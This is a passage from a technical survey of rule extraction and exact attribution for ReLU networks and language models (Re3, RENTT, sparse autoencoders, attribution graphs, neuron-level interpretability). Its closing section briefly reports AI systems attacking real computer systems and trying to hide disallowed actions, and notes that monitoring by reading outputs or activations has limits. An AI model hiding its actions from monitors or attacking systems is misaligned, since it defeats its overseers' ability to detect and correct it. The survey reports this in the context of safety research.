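| OFF | ON | OFF | $x_1 \leq x_2$, $1 < x_1 + x_2 \leq 2$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 2$ | – |
| ON | OFF | ON | $x_1 - x_2 > 1$, $x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$ | $x_1 - x_2 - 1$ | (2, −2) |
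| ON | OFF | OFF | $0 < x_1 - x_2 \leq 1$, $x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$ | $x_1 - x_2 - 1$ | – |
| OFF | OFF | OFF | $x_1 \leq x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$ | $-1$ | E |

Three units have eight possible patterns, but $g$ can't be ON when both first-layer units are OFF, so there are seven regions. The table describes the network completely. It separates A from C, which no rule about the first layer's ON and OFF states can do. It also classifies (2, −2) correctly, unlike the tree fitted to the five example points.

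Stopping the product early also gives exact attribution scores for hidden units. When $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both ON, the condition "$g$ is ON" in a layer rule means $2x_1 - 2 > 0$. The coefficients show how each feature affects the condition, so no heatmap is needed.

### Re3: the formula for one input

Listing every region is feasible for three units but not for hundreds, but explaining a single prediction requires only one region. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses this in its method, Re3, which runs an input through the network, records which units are ON, and multiplies the matrices. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Each feature's score is its coefficient times its input value, and the scores plus the constant add up exactly to the network's output.

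The formula also gives the effect of changing an input. For example, if $x_1$ falls from 2 to 1.5 at A, $g$ falls from 2 to 1. The result is exact as long as the changed input stays in the same region.

Re3 also converts the scores into contributions to the probability of a class by multiplying them by the slope of the softmax. This step is less exact because the softmax is a curve. Suppose there are two classes and one feature alone puts the first class's output 10 above the second's. The probability of the first class is then 0.99995, but the curve is almost flat there, so the feature's score is only about 0.0005, which could mislead a reader into thinking that the feature hardly matters.

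Barua and colleagues tested Re3 on five tabular datasets: iris flowers, wheat seeds, phone motion sensors, a diabetes survey and spam emails. The networks had hidden layers of 8 units, 8 and 4 units, or 16, 8 and 4 units. Re3 reproduced every prediction. The table shows how many regions contained data. The training example counts are based on their use of 80% of each dataset for training.

| Dataset | Training examples | Regions, 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | Regions with test data, 3 layers | Of these, not seen in training |
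|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 120 | 12 | 17 | 35 | 11 | 2 |
| Seeds | 168 | 26 | 33 | 52 | 25 | 8 |
| Phone sensors | 25,593 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 722 | 86 |
| Diabetes | 202,944 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 1,035 | 77 |
| Spam | 3,681 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 507 | 235 |

Some of the small networks are quite readable in this form. In the diabetes network with one hidden layer, the two largest regions contain 88% of the test cases, so two formulas cover most people in the survey. With three hidden layers, the two largest regions contain only 11%. The three-layer spam network has about one region for every two training emails, and nearly half the regions that contain test emails contain no training emails. (The three-layer networks also have more units, so depth alone may not explain the increase.)

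Images are harder for Re3. In networks that took the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input, Barua and colleagues found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, or nearly one per image. They then added convolutional layers that reduced each image to 128 features, and applied Re3 only to the layers after these. This lowered the number of regions for MNIST to between 3,227 and 6,623. The change helped less for Fashion-MNIST, where the number rose from 4,220 to 6,523 in the network with one hidden layer. The formulas in this version also use the 128 learned features instead of the pixels, so another method is needed to explain what those features respond to.

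### RENTT: the regions as a decision tree

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, arrange the regions in a tree. Their algorithm, RENTT, gives each hidden unit one level of the tree, where a condition on the input determines whether the unit is ON. In the small network, the first two conditions are $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1 > 0$. The third depends on which of these hold. It is $2x_1 - 2 > 0$ if both do, and $x_1 + x_2 - 2 > 0$ if only the second does. Each leaf contains the affine formula for its region.

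Unlike the layer trees of Mouton and Davel, RENTT's tree tests every unit in every layer, using conditions derived from the network's weights, and returns the network's output.

A full tree for $n$ units would have up to $2^n$ leaves, so RENTT builds only the branches that contain data:

1. Run the whole dataset through the network and record which patterns of states occur in the first hidden layer.
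2. For each pattern that occurs, multiply the matrices to get the conditions for the next layer, and add a node to the tree.
3. Extend the patterns with the states of the next layer, and repeat until the output.

With the five example points as data, RENTT would keep four leaves, one for A and D and one each for B, C and E. The input (2, −2) would have no leaf. A program can add the missing branch later, but only if it still has the original network. The tree is therefore exact for the data it was built from but incomplete for other inputs. Monke and colleagues mention a safer version that would remove only the branches that no input can reach, but would need much more time and memory.

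Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with ECDT, an algorithm from 2020, on three small datasets, and fitted the runtime to a power of the number of hidden units. The exponent was 1.3 to 1.5 for RENTT and about 19 for ECDT. Doubling the number of units therefore makes RENTT take two to three times as long, and ECDT about 500,000 times as long. For memory, the exponent was 1.7 to 1.9 for RENTT and about 8.7 for ECDT. They estimate by extrapolation that with 10,000 hidden units, RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

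Most of the gain probably comes from skipping empty branches. A tree built from the 150 flowers in the iris dataset can't have more than 150 leaves, however large the network is. A large set of images, nearly all in regions of their own, would produce a far larger tree. The published program also handles only fully connected networks, although the derivation covers convolutional and recurrent ones. A layer that takes the maximum of each 2-by-2 block needs six comparisons per block, and each becomes a question in the tree. Tanh and sigmoid units have no linear pieces. RENTT can approximate their curves with short straight segments, but using more segments adds branches at every level.

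The tree itself is too complex to read, as Monke and colleagues concede, so they summarise it with two kinds of score. A feature's effect is its coefficient in the region's formula, which shows how much the output changes when the feature increases by one. Its contribution is the effect times the feature's value. If $M_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$:

$$\text{effect}_j = M_j, \qquad \text{contribution}_j = M_j\,x_j$$

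| Input | Effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Constant | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | 2 and 0 | 4 and 0 | −2 | 2 |
| B = (2, 3) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 3 | −2 | 3 |

They also average these scores over regions and over the whole dataset. As a check, they trained one network to compute $|x|$ and another to compute $4x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$. The effects matched these functions. In the first network, the effect of $x$ was −1 below zero and 1 above zero, and in the second, the effect of $x_1$ was 4.

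The tree can also help developers diagnose problems with the network. It shows how many examples fall in each region, and therefore where the network has had little training data. Some of the networks that Monke and colleagues converted used a single affine formula for all the data, which suggests that these networks were more complex than the task required.

### What the exact scores leave out

Monke and colleagues call their scores the ground truth and use them to judge SHAP and LIME. The scores describe the formula correctly, but the formula doesn't determine how much credit each feature deserves. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the coefficients are the same as the gradient, and that multiplying them by the input gives gradient times input. The exact scores therefore have the weaknesses of that method.

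In the earlier example, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the only feature gets a score of 0. The rule adds the region's condition, $x \geq 1$, which shows that the output is constant only because $x$ is large enough.

The same is true of $x_2$ at the input A, where its effect is zero. The conditions $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ limit this zero effect to values of $x_2$ between −1 and 2. Outside this range $g$ rises in both directions, reaching 3 at both $x_2 = -2$ and $x_2 = 3$, but a reader with only the score would think that $x_2$ was irrelevant.

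Contributions also depend on where a feature's zero is set. Measuring $x_1$ from 2 instead of 0 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it lowers the contribution of $x_1$ at A from 4 to 0 and raises the constant from −2 to 2. Similarly, a temperature can have a large contribution in Fahrenheit and none in Celsius. Choosing the zero plays the same role as choosing the baseline in other attribution methods.

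### Abrupt changes at the boundaries

A formula applies only inside its region, and the scores can jump at the boundary even though the output does not. For example, the inputs (2, 1.99) and (2, 2.01) are almost identical, and $g$ barely changes, from 2 to 2.01. But the contributions are 4 and 0 for the first input and 2 and 2.01 for the second.

Barua and colleagues respond by reporting how far each input is from the nearest boundary. For a unit with value $z$ before the ReLU and incoming weights $w$, the distance is

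$$\rho = \frac{|z|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

and the smallest $\rho$ over all units shows how much an input can change before its formula might stop applying. They measured this on the iris test flowers, with every feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The median distance was 0.145 for the network with two hidden layers and 0.109 for the one with three. With three layers, only 6.7% of the flowers could move by 0.5 in any direction and stay in their region. Most realistic what-if questions would therefore need a new formula.

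The distances are approximate for deeper layers. The weights $w$ of a second-layer unit apply to the first layer's values, not to the input, so the formula should use the unit's coefficients from the matrix product. For C = (0.8, 0.5), the printed formula gives 0.21 as the smallest distance, but the boundary $x_1 = 1$ is only 0.2 away. In a deeper network, the formula could overestimate or underestimate the distance by more.

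### Too many regions and too many conditions

A more serious objection is that exact rules can be too specific to explain much. A region depends on the states in every layer, so a network has at least as many occupied regions as its most fragmented layer has encodings. In Mouton and Davel's ten-layer network for MNIST, the first layer was the most fragmented. Because of that layer, an exact description would take over 54,000 rules, nearly every one applying to only one training image, whereas their tree for the last layer needs only nine questions.

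Re3 avoids this problem by explaining one prediction at a time. This works well for debugging a particular error, but it doesn't show what two images of the same digit have in common, which is a large part of what people want from a rule.

Each rule is also long, with one condition for every hidden unit, and each condition can involve every input feature. A rule for Mouton and Davel's network can have up to 1,000 conditions, each involving up to 784 pixels. Many of the conditions may be redundant. For example, a rule that requires $x_1 + x_2 > 2$ doesn't also need $x_1 + x_2 > 1$.

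In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) shorten the rules by removing redundant conditions. To explain why a network chose a class, they combine the conditions that define the input's region with those under which that class has the highest output. They then check each condition by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and remove any that the others already imply. The remaining conditions form the explanation.

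They also answer "why not" questions, such as why the network did not choose another class. If the other class is possible somewhere in the same region, the answer is the condition that separates the two classes there. For A, $g$ could be OFF in the region where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are ON, so the answer to "why not negative?" is $x_1 > 1$. If the other class is impossible in the region, the algorithm changes the state of one unit at a time, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the class is possible. The answer is then the list of conditions that differ between the two regions. The search takes $2^n$ steps in the worst case.

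These answers can mislead. At the input E = (0.2, 0.3), both first-layer units are OFF, and no input in that region is positive. Turning $h_2$ ON leads to a region where positive inputs exist, so the algorithm could answer that E is not positive because $x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$. But making that condition false is not enough to make the input positive. The input (0.6, 0.6) doesn't meet the condition and is still negative, because the sum would have to exceed 2.

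Woods and colleagues concede that their explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" because the conditions are so numerous and complex. They suggest training networks with many zero weights, so that each condition involves fewer features. Another option is to describe a region by its corners, which give a range for each feature, but a region in $d$ dimensions may have $2^d$ corners or more. They had control systems with few inputs in mind and have not yet reported any experiments.

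### Following only some of the units

Lim and colleagues make explanations clearer by leaving some ON units out of the formula. They call a connected set of units a path. To get a path's formula, they multiply the weights along each route from the input to the output that passes only through those units, then add up the products.

They illustrate this with a network of three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

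$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4)$$

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 + 2) - 1$$

The class is positive when $y$ is above zero. At the input (1, 4), all three units are ON, $y$ is 3, and the exact formula is $y = -2x_1 + 5$. The formula doesn't include $x_2$ because $x_2$ raises both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the effects of these increases on $y$ cancel. Lim and colleagues consider this conflicting evidence, since $h_1$ counts towards the positive class and $h_2$ against it. They keep only the path through $h_1$, whose formula is $x_2 - x_1$, so $x_2$ now counts for the class and $x_1$ against it.

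The path is easier to understand than the full formula, but it is no longer exact. It includes only the evidence for the class, so it leaves out a unit that is ON and lowers the output. With the same constant of 1 as the full formula, it gives 4 instead of 3.

Their algorithm chooses the units by working backwards from the output. At each layer, it computes how much each unit raises the chosen class compared with the others. It keeps the highest-scoring units, up to a set number, as long as their scores exceed 1 divided by the number of classes.

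They tested the method on VGG16 with photographs from ten ImageNet classes. For one picture of a fox, starting from different units in the last hidden layer gave separate maps. One map marked the eyes and another marked an ear. The network classified a picture of a mantis as a prison, and the map for "prison" marked a background that looked like bars.

They also added pixels to an image in order of their scores and measured how quickly the network recognised the class (insertion), then removed pixels in the same order and measured how quickly it stopped recognising the class (deletion). Both results are areas under the curve, and a good map has a high value for insertion and a low one for deletion.

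| Map | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.883 | 0.215 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| Pathwise explanation | 0.936 | 0.179 |

The path's map had the best insertion score and the third-best deletion score of the seven methods compared. It did better on both tests than gradient times input, the exact formula's own map. This is not very surprising, because both tests change large parts of the image, which almost certainly moves it to another region, where the exact formula no longer applies.

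### Merging regions

Other researchers keep all the units but group the regions. This is easiest with one hidden layer, because each ON unit adds fixed weights to the formula. In the small network, $h_1$ contributes the coefficients (1, −1) to the value of $g$ before the ReLU, and $h_2$ contributes (1, 1). When both are ON, these add up to (2, 0). A layer with 20 units can have about a million regions, but 20 sets of coefficients produce all the formulas.

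*Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) uses this to look for logical expressions that several regions share, by rounding the coefficients to a few bits and searching for recurring patterns. But the network must take every combination of the original attributes as a separate input, so ten attributes require 1,024 inputs.

REALM works for larger networks, but it replaces the original network with a simpler one. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, build it in four steps:

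1. Train a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original network.
2. Cluster the student's encodings into $K$ groups, giving more weight to differences in units that are ON.
3. Fit one linear model to each group. A prediction is a weighted average of these models, in which one model usually has nearly all the weight.
4. Fit another linear model, the explanatory gate, that predicts an input's group from its features.

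A reader then gets two short explanations. The gate's coefficients show why an input belongs to its group, and the group's linear model shows how the features lead to the prediction. On three tabular datasets, REALM was more accurate than the other interpretable models that Cheng and colleagues tried, but less accurate than an ordinary neural network. On MNIST, the groups matched handwriting styles. One group contained strongly slanted 1s, and another contained thin, upright 1s.

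Neither REALM's rules nor its scores are exact for the original network, because the student only imitates that network, each group merges many regions, and the linear models learn from the true labels as well as from data that the original network labelled. High accuracy therefore doesn't establish that REALM's explanation describes the original network.

The number of groups also involves a compromise. More groups can follow the data more closely, but each has fewer examples, and small changes in the input are more likely to move it to another group. Cheng and colleagues analysed an idealised version in which the group with the highest linear score wins and random noise disturbs the input. Their guarantee that the group will probably stay the same requires the winner's lead $m$ to satisfy

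$$m > 2\sigma B\sqrt{2\ln(K-1)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $B$ is a limit on the size of the weights in the scores. Going from 10 groups to 150 raises the required lead by about half and leaves each group with a fifteenth of the examples. In practice, they used 150 groups for a dataset of house prices in California, and the gate predicted the groups less accurately there than on the other tabular datasets.

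For images, both the gate and the linear models use features from convolutional layers, as Re3 did in its image tests. One condition for belonging to a group of MNIST digits is a high value of the feature g_613, which needs explaining as much as "unit 66 is ON" does.

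## Rules over learned features in language models

A condition such as "unit 66 is ON" is easy to explain only if unit 66 responds to one thing, and many units respond to more than one. In the best-known example, which Cammarata describes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a unit in an image classifier responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. No single name fits a condition on a polysemantic unit, and an attribution map for a picture of a cat doesn't show that the unit also responds to cars.

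Many language model researchers therefore use sparse features instead of single units. A sparse feature is a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of units) that is active on few inputs. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) write rules whose conditions are sparse features, and use attribution to choose them.

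### Sparse features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the usual explanation for polysemantic units: a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. This is known as superposition. For example, a layer with two units can represent three concepts by giving each one a direction:

$$d_1 = (0.87,\ 0.5), \qquad d_2 = (-0.87,\ 0.5), \qquad d_3 = (0,\ -1)$$

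The second unit has the value 0.5 whether the first or the second concept is present, so a condition on that unit can't tell them apart, but the concepts' directions can. To measure a concept, one multiplies each unit's value by the matching component of the concept's direction, adds up the products and sets negative results to zero. When only the first concept is present, the three measurements are about 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are present together, each measures only 0.5, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once.

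In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find them. For an activation vector $x$, it computes the strength $f_j(x)$ of each feature and uses these strengths to rebuild $x$:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde{d}_j \cdot x), \qquad x \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Training adjusts the directions $\tilde{d}_j$ and $d_j$ to make the rebuilt vector as close to $x$ as possible, while a penalty keeps most strengths at zero. Features usually far outnumber units. For example, Friedman and colleagues used an autoencoder with 24,576 features for activations of 768 numbers.

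The learned features have no names, so researchers usually interpret one by reading the texts that activate it most. Friedman and colleagues consider this method subjective and often misleading. They wanted to describe each feature by the patterns of words that turn it on or off.

### An attention head in terms of features

A language model such as GPT-2 divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. GPT-2 is a transformer, in which MLP layers alternate with attention layers. An MLP layer works like the feedforward layers described earlier and processes each token separately. An attention layer has several heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. At token $t$, a head computes a weighted average over all tokens $i$ up to $t$:

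$$y_t = \sum_{i \leq t} a_{t,i}\, W_V x_i, \qquad a_{t,i} \propto \exp\big(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_i\big)$$

The weights $a_{t,i}$ are the head's attention. They add up to 1, so more attention to one token means less for the others.

Friedman and colleagues replace each $x$ in these formulas with its sparse features. They call a feature of an earlier token a key feature $k$ and a feature of the current token a query feature $q$. If $u$ is the direction of a feature in the head's output, two kinds of score determine when that output feature is active:

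$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$$

The value score measures how much $k$ raises the output feature when the head attends to a token with $k$. The attention score measures how much $q$ at the current token increases the head's attention to a token with $k$. Both come directly from the weights and are the same for every text.

### Three kinds of rule

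If both scores are high, the result is a skip-gram rule, written $[k] \dots [q] \rightarrow u$, which means that $u$ is active when a token with $k$ appears somewhere before a token with $q$. One feature in GPT-2's first layer is active at "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". Its highest-scoring pair has the key "If", with a value score of 0.139, and the query "then", with an attention score of 0.132. This pair explains most of the examples. Describing other features takes a list of pairs joined by OR. A feature for texts about cars has the keys "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck". All three pair with the query "sober", and the first two also pair with "cruise".

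An absence rule describes what suppresses a feature. For example, another first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, and its main pair is [://] … [com]. If "twitter" also appears, the feature is much weaker or inactive. The key "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) but a lower value score (−0.007 against 0.119).

An example with invented attention weights shows how this works. Suppose that "://" gets four times the attention of an ordinary token and "twitter" six times, and that there are eight ordinary tokens with a value score of zero. If every feature has a strength of 1, the output is

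$$\frac{4 \times 0.119}{8 + 4} \approx 0.040 \ \text{ without "twitter"}, \qquad \frac{4 \times 0.119 - 6 \times 0.007}{8 + 4 + 6} \approx 0.024 \ \text{ with it}$$

The output would still fall to 0.026 if the value score for "twitter" were exactly zero. Nearly all of the drop comes from the attention that "twitter" takes away from "://".

A counting rule depends on how often a word appears. One feature of head 10 in the first layer tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times. A head can count by giving a fixed weight to the token at the start of the text. If that weight is 4 and each "games" gets a weight of 1, $n$ appearances receive $n/(n+4)$ of the attention, which is 0.2 for one and 0.33 for two. A feature with a threshold of 0.3 would then be active only if "games" appeared at least twice, much like an M-of-N rule. A head can also compare two words if one promotes the feature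 and the other suppresses it.

### Selecting the rules by attribution

With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible query-key pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They then rank these 10,000 candidate pairs in one of two ways.

The weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores. The gradient-based ranking multiplies each pair's attention score by a mask $m_{q,k}$, which is set to 1, and measures how much the output feature $g$ would change if the mask changed slightly. The importance of a pair is the average of this slope over a small set of training texts. If $s$ is the pair's contribution to the attention score in one text, then at $m_{q,k} = 1$

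$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial m_{q,k}} = s\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial s}$$

This is gradient times input, with a pair of features inside the head in place of a pixel. It favours pairs that occur in text, while the weight-based ranking may select a high-scoring pair that almost never appears. But it has the usual problem with flat functions. If a head already gives 99% of its attention to one token, a small change in the score has almost no effect, so the pair responsible may look unimportant.

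Both rankings take their candidates from the keys with the highest value scores, so neither is designed to find absence rules. Friedman and colleagues look for these rules separately by taking the best pair for a feature and checking whether any other key attracts more attention from the same query but has a negative value score. They call such a key a distractor.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on each attention head of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They sampled 100 features per head and, for each one, collected the texts on which it was most active and an equal number of random texts on which it was inactive. The rules predict that a feature is active if at least one selected pair occurs. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of active cases that they correctly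 predict.

Adding rules improved the approximation, and about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Gradient-based selection reached higher recall with fewer rules than weight-based selection, but had lower precision. Features in higher layers needed more rules and still had worse scores. The researchers suggest that the sparse features themselves may be part of the reason.

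The precision figures are inflated for two reasons. First, a set of rules that never predicts "active" counts as having a precision of 1, which raises the scores of short lists of rare pairs. Second, half of the test texts are active, and the inactive ones are random, so few of them resemble the active ones. A set of rules that matches 90% of active cases and 5% of inactive ones has a precision of about 95% in a balanced test. If the feature is active on only one token in a thousand, the rules' precision in ordinary text is about 2%.

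When testing absence rules, Friedman and colleagues found that between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and that the output feature was weaker in these examples. For first-layer features, they then inserted one to four copies of the distractor at the beginning of texts that matched a rule. The average activation fell as they added more copies. This is better evidence than the correlation, but any added word takes up some attention, and they did not compare the distractor with a neutral word.

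It is harder to say how common absence rules are. In different places, the paper puts the share of features with a distractor at over a quarter, over a third and a majority. A distractor found in the weights also may not appear often in real text.

The rules are also incomplete. Each uses one feature per token, though attention may depend on a balance of several, including features for position. An input feature corresponds to a word in the first layer, but in later layers it results from earlier attention layers and from MLP layers, which the method ignores. The rules don't explain how the output feature affects the model's prediction.

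### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trace a prediction through the whole model instead, but for one prompt at a time. They replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse features trained to reproduce those layers' outputs. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. To explain a prompt, they then:

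1. Run the prompt through the model, and keep its attention weights fixed at the values they had.
2. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the model's activations.
3. Compute a score for every connection between active features, equal to the activation $a_s$ of the source times the weight $w_{s \to t}$ of the connection.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little to the output.

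With the attention fixed, the scores $a_s\,w_{s \to t}$ entering a feature add up to its value before its threshold, much as the contributions in a linear region add up to a ReLU unit's value. The features and scores form an attribution graph. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from those features to others that promote "DAG".

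The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the graph reproduces the model's output exactly only because of the error terms. Without these terms, and with attention free to change, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard: the model was right on them but less than 80% confident.

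Ameisen and colleagues also switched features off in the real model and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graph predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors built up over later layers. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable agreement in a similar test on FLUX.1, a model that generates images. So the graphs are useful for suggesting which features matter, but much less reliable for predicting exact effects several layers later.

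The graphs are also large. Pruning typically removes nine in ten features and reduces the share of behaviour explained by only 20%, but a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

### Why the model attended to a word

Fixing the attention weights simplifies the scores but leaves out how the model computes those weights. In the "twitter" example, the fixed-attention score of "twitter" is $-6 \times 0.007/18 \approx -0.002$, although removing the word would raise the output by 0.016. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in real prompts. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word.

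In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key features. Apart from bias and error terms, these contributions are the same products, $f_q(x_t)\,f_k(x_i)\,\text{attn}(q,k)$, as in Friedman and colleagues' formula. Kamath and colleagues also measured how much each head contributes to every connection in the graph.

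For "Aunt Sally", the researchers found that some heads first copy information about "Aunt" to the word "Sally". At the final "Aunt", other heads then attend to tokens with a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed this key feature in the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond if the features for "banana" and the stated colour match, and others respond if they don't. The model doesn't seem to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the answer. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

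Kamath and colleagues found pairs such as [banana] … [yellow], which resemble skip-gram rules, by examining particular prompts. They didn't test how often such a pair predicts the output in other texts. Their method also explains attention scores before the softmax makes them sum to 1, so a person has to look for distractors by hand. Because the method uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, attribution through the MLP layers is not linear and may apply only very close to the chosen prompt.

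| | Rules for attention features | Attribution graph | Graph with attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | when one output feature is active | one prediction | one prediction, including why heads attended where they did |
| Applies to | all texts, approximately | one prompt | one prompt |
| Distracting words | absence rules | mostly hidden | visible, but found by hand |
| MLP layers | ignored | linear scores between features | slopes at the given prompt |
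| Effect on the model's output | not included | included | included |

### From one prompt to all prompts

It would be useful to have one graph that holds for every prompt. The direct connection between two transcoder features has a fixed weight $V_{st}$, so a program can compute it without any text. But among millions of features, many pairs have large weights and are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference, and reduce it by taking into account how often the two features are active together:

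$$V'_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\;V_{st}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts. This makes many connections easier to interpret, but it creates a problem for absence rules. If one feature always prevents another from being active, the two are never active together, and the formula gives their connection a weight of zero.

The method worked best on the narrow task of adding numbers up to 99. The features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for numbers ending in 5. One could write this as an OR rule that holds across many prompts.

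In some cases, the features may be too specific to give short rules. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders had even more specific features. A rule for predicting "during" would have to list features for different contexts.

Many features may not have a simple name either. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested whether the words a feature promotes are variants of one word or closely related. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed, although this share depends on the researchers' choice of thresholds. In 88% to 100% of the pairs tested at each layer, switching off a feature that passed changed the prediction of its main word more than switching off a comparable feature that failed. Features without a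 clear word may still direct attention in the next layer, so a rule that leaves them out could miss part of the computation.

### Short rules for text classifiers

Rules are easier to extract when the model only chooses between a few classes. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied language models fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting spam or toxic comments. They converted the activations at each token into scores for words in the model's vocabulary and treated each high-scoring word as a condition. Because these conditions depend on the model's activations, "worse" can be present even if the text doesn't contain the word. They also applied the procedure to sparse features.

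J-Miner keeps the conditions whose frequency differs most between the classes the model predicts. It then fits either a logical rule with at most five conditions or a weighted sum. With $c_j = 1$ if condition $j$ holds and 0 otherwise, the sum is

$$z = b + \sum_j w_j\,c_j$$

and the model's predicted class is positive, according to the rule, if $z > 0$. Each $w_j\,c_j$ is the condition's exact contribution to the rule's decision, so a single formula provides both a rule and attribution scores.

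Across six tasks with two classes each, one condition reproduced 76.7% of the models' decisions on average, and a weighted sum of 16 conditions reproduced 88.8%. Always choosing the most common class would match 50% to 57%. Deleting the words that the rule identified as important changed the models' scores in the predicted direction more often than deleting random words did.

The rules agreed with the models in 66.2% of the 281 cases the models got wrong. But when Gao and colleagues kept the same conditions and fitted the weights to the true labels, agreement barely changed, at 88.7% overall and 63.7% on the errors. Most of the agreement may therefore come from conditions that are useful for the task rather than from how each model combines them.

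### A return to single neurons

Two publications from Goodfire, an interpretability company, question whether sparse features are necessary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined single neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. Most neurons had one main role. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers increased its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Short descriptions were enough to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given text or a random one.

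Cammarata, one of the researchers, argues in an informal essay that superposition was the wrong explanation for many polysemantic units, and that weaknesses in older image models caused much of the problem. For another Qwen model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron sides have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, but stresses that the figure depends on how one counts weak activations and related meanings.

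If this is right, rules could again be written over single neurons, but probably not with simple ON/OFF states. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest positive and negative activations, so the conditions would need thresholds. Their 95% also comes from comparing against random text, which is easier than separating similar texts. A neuron with one main function may still have no short rule over the layer below, as Odense and d'Avila Garcez found in much smaller networks.

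### Less emphasis on complete explanations

A complete account of a network is no longer the main goal of some of the researchers who developed these methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now focuses on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

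Lindsey gives several reasons. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while investigating unwanted behaviour has become more urgent after some AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide disallowed actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their outputs may no longer be enough to catch such behaviour. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving more practical, and Anthropic already uses them for monitoring, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

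## Does a layer's rule show what the network uses?

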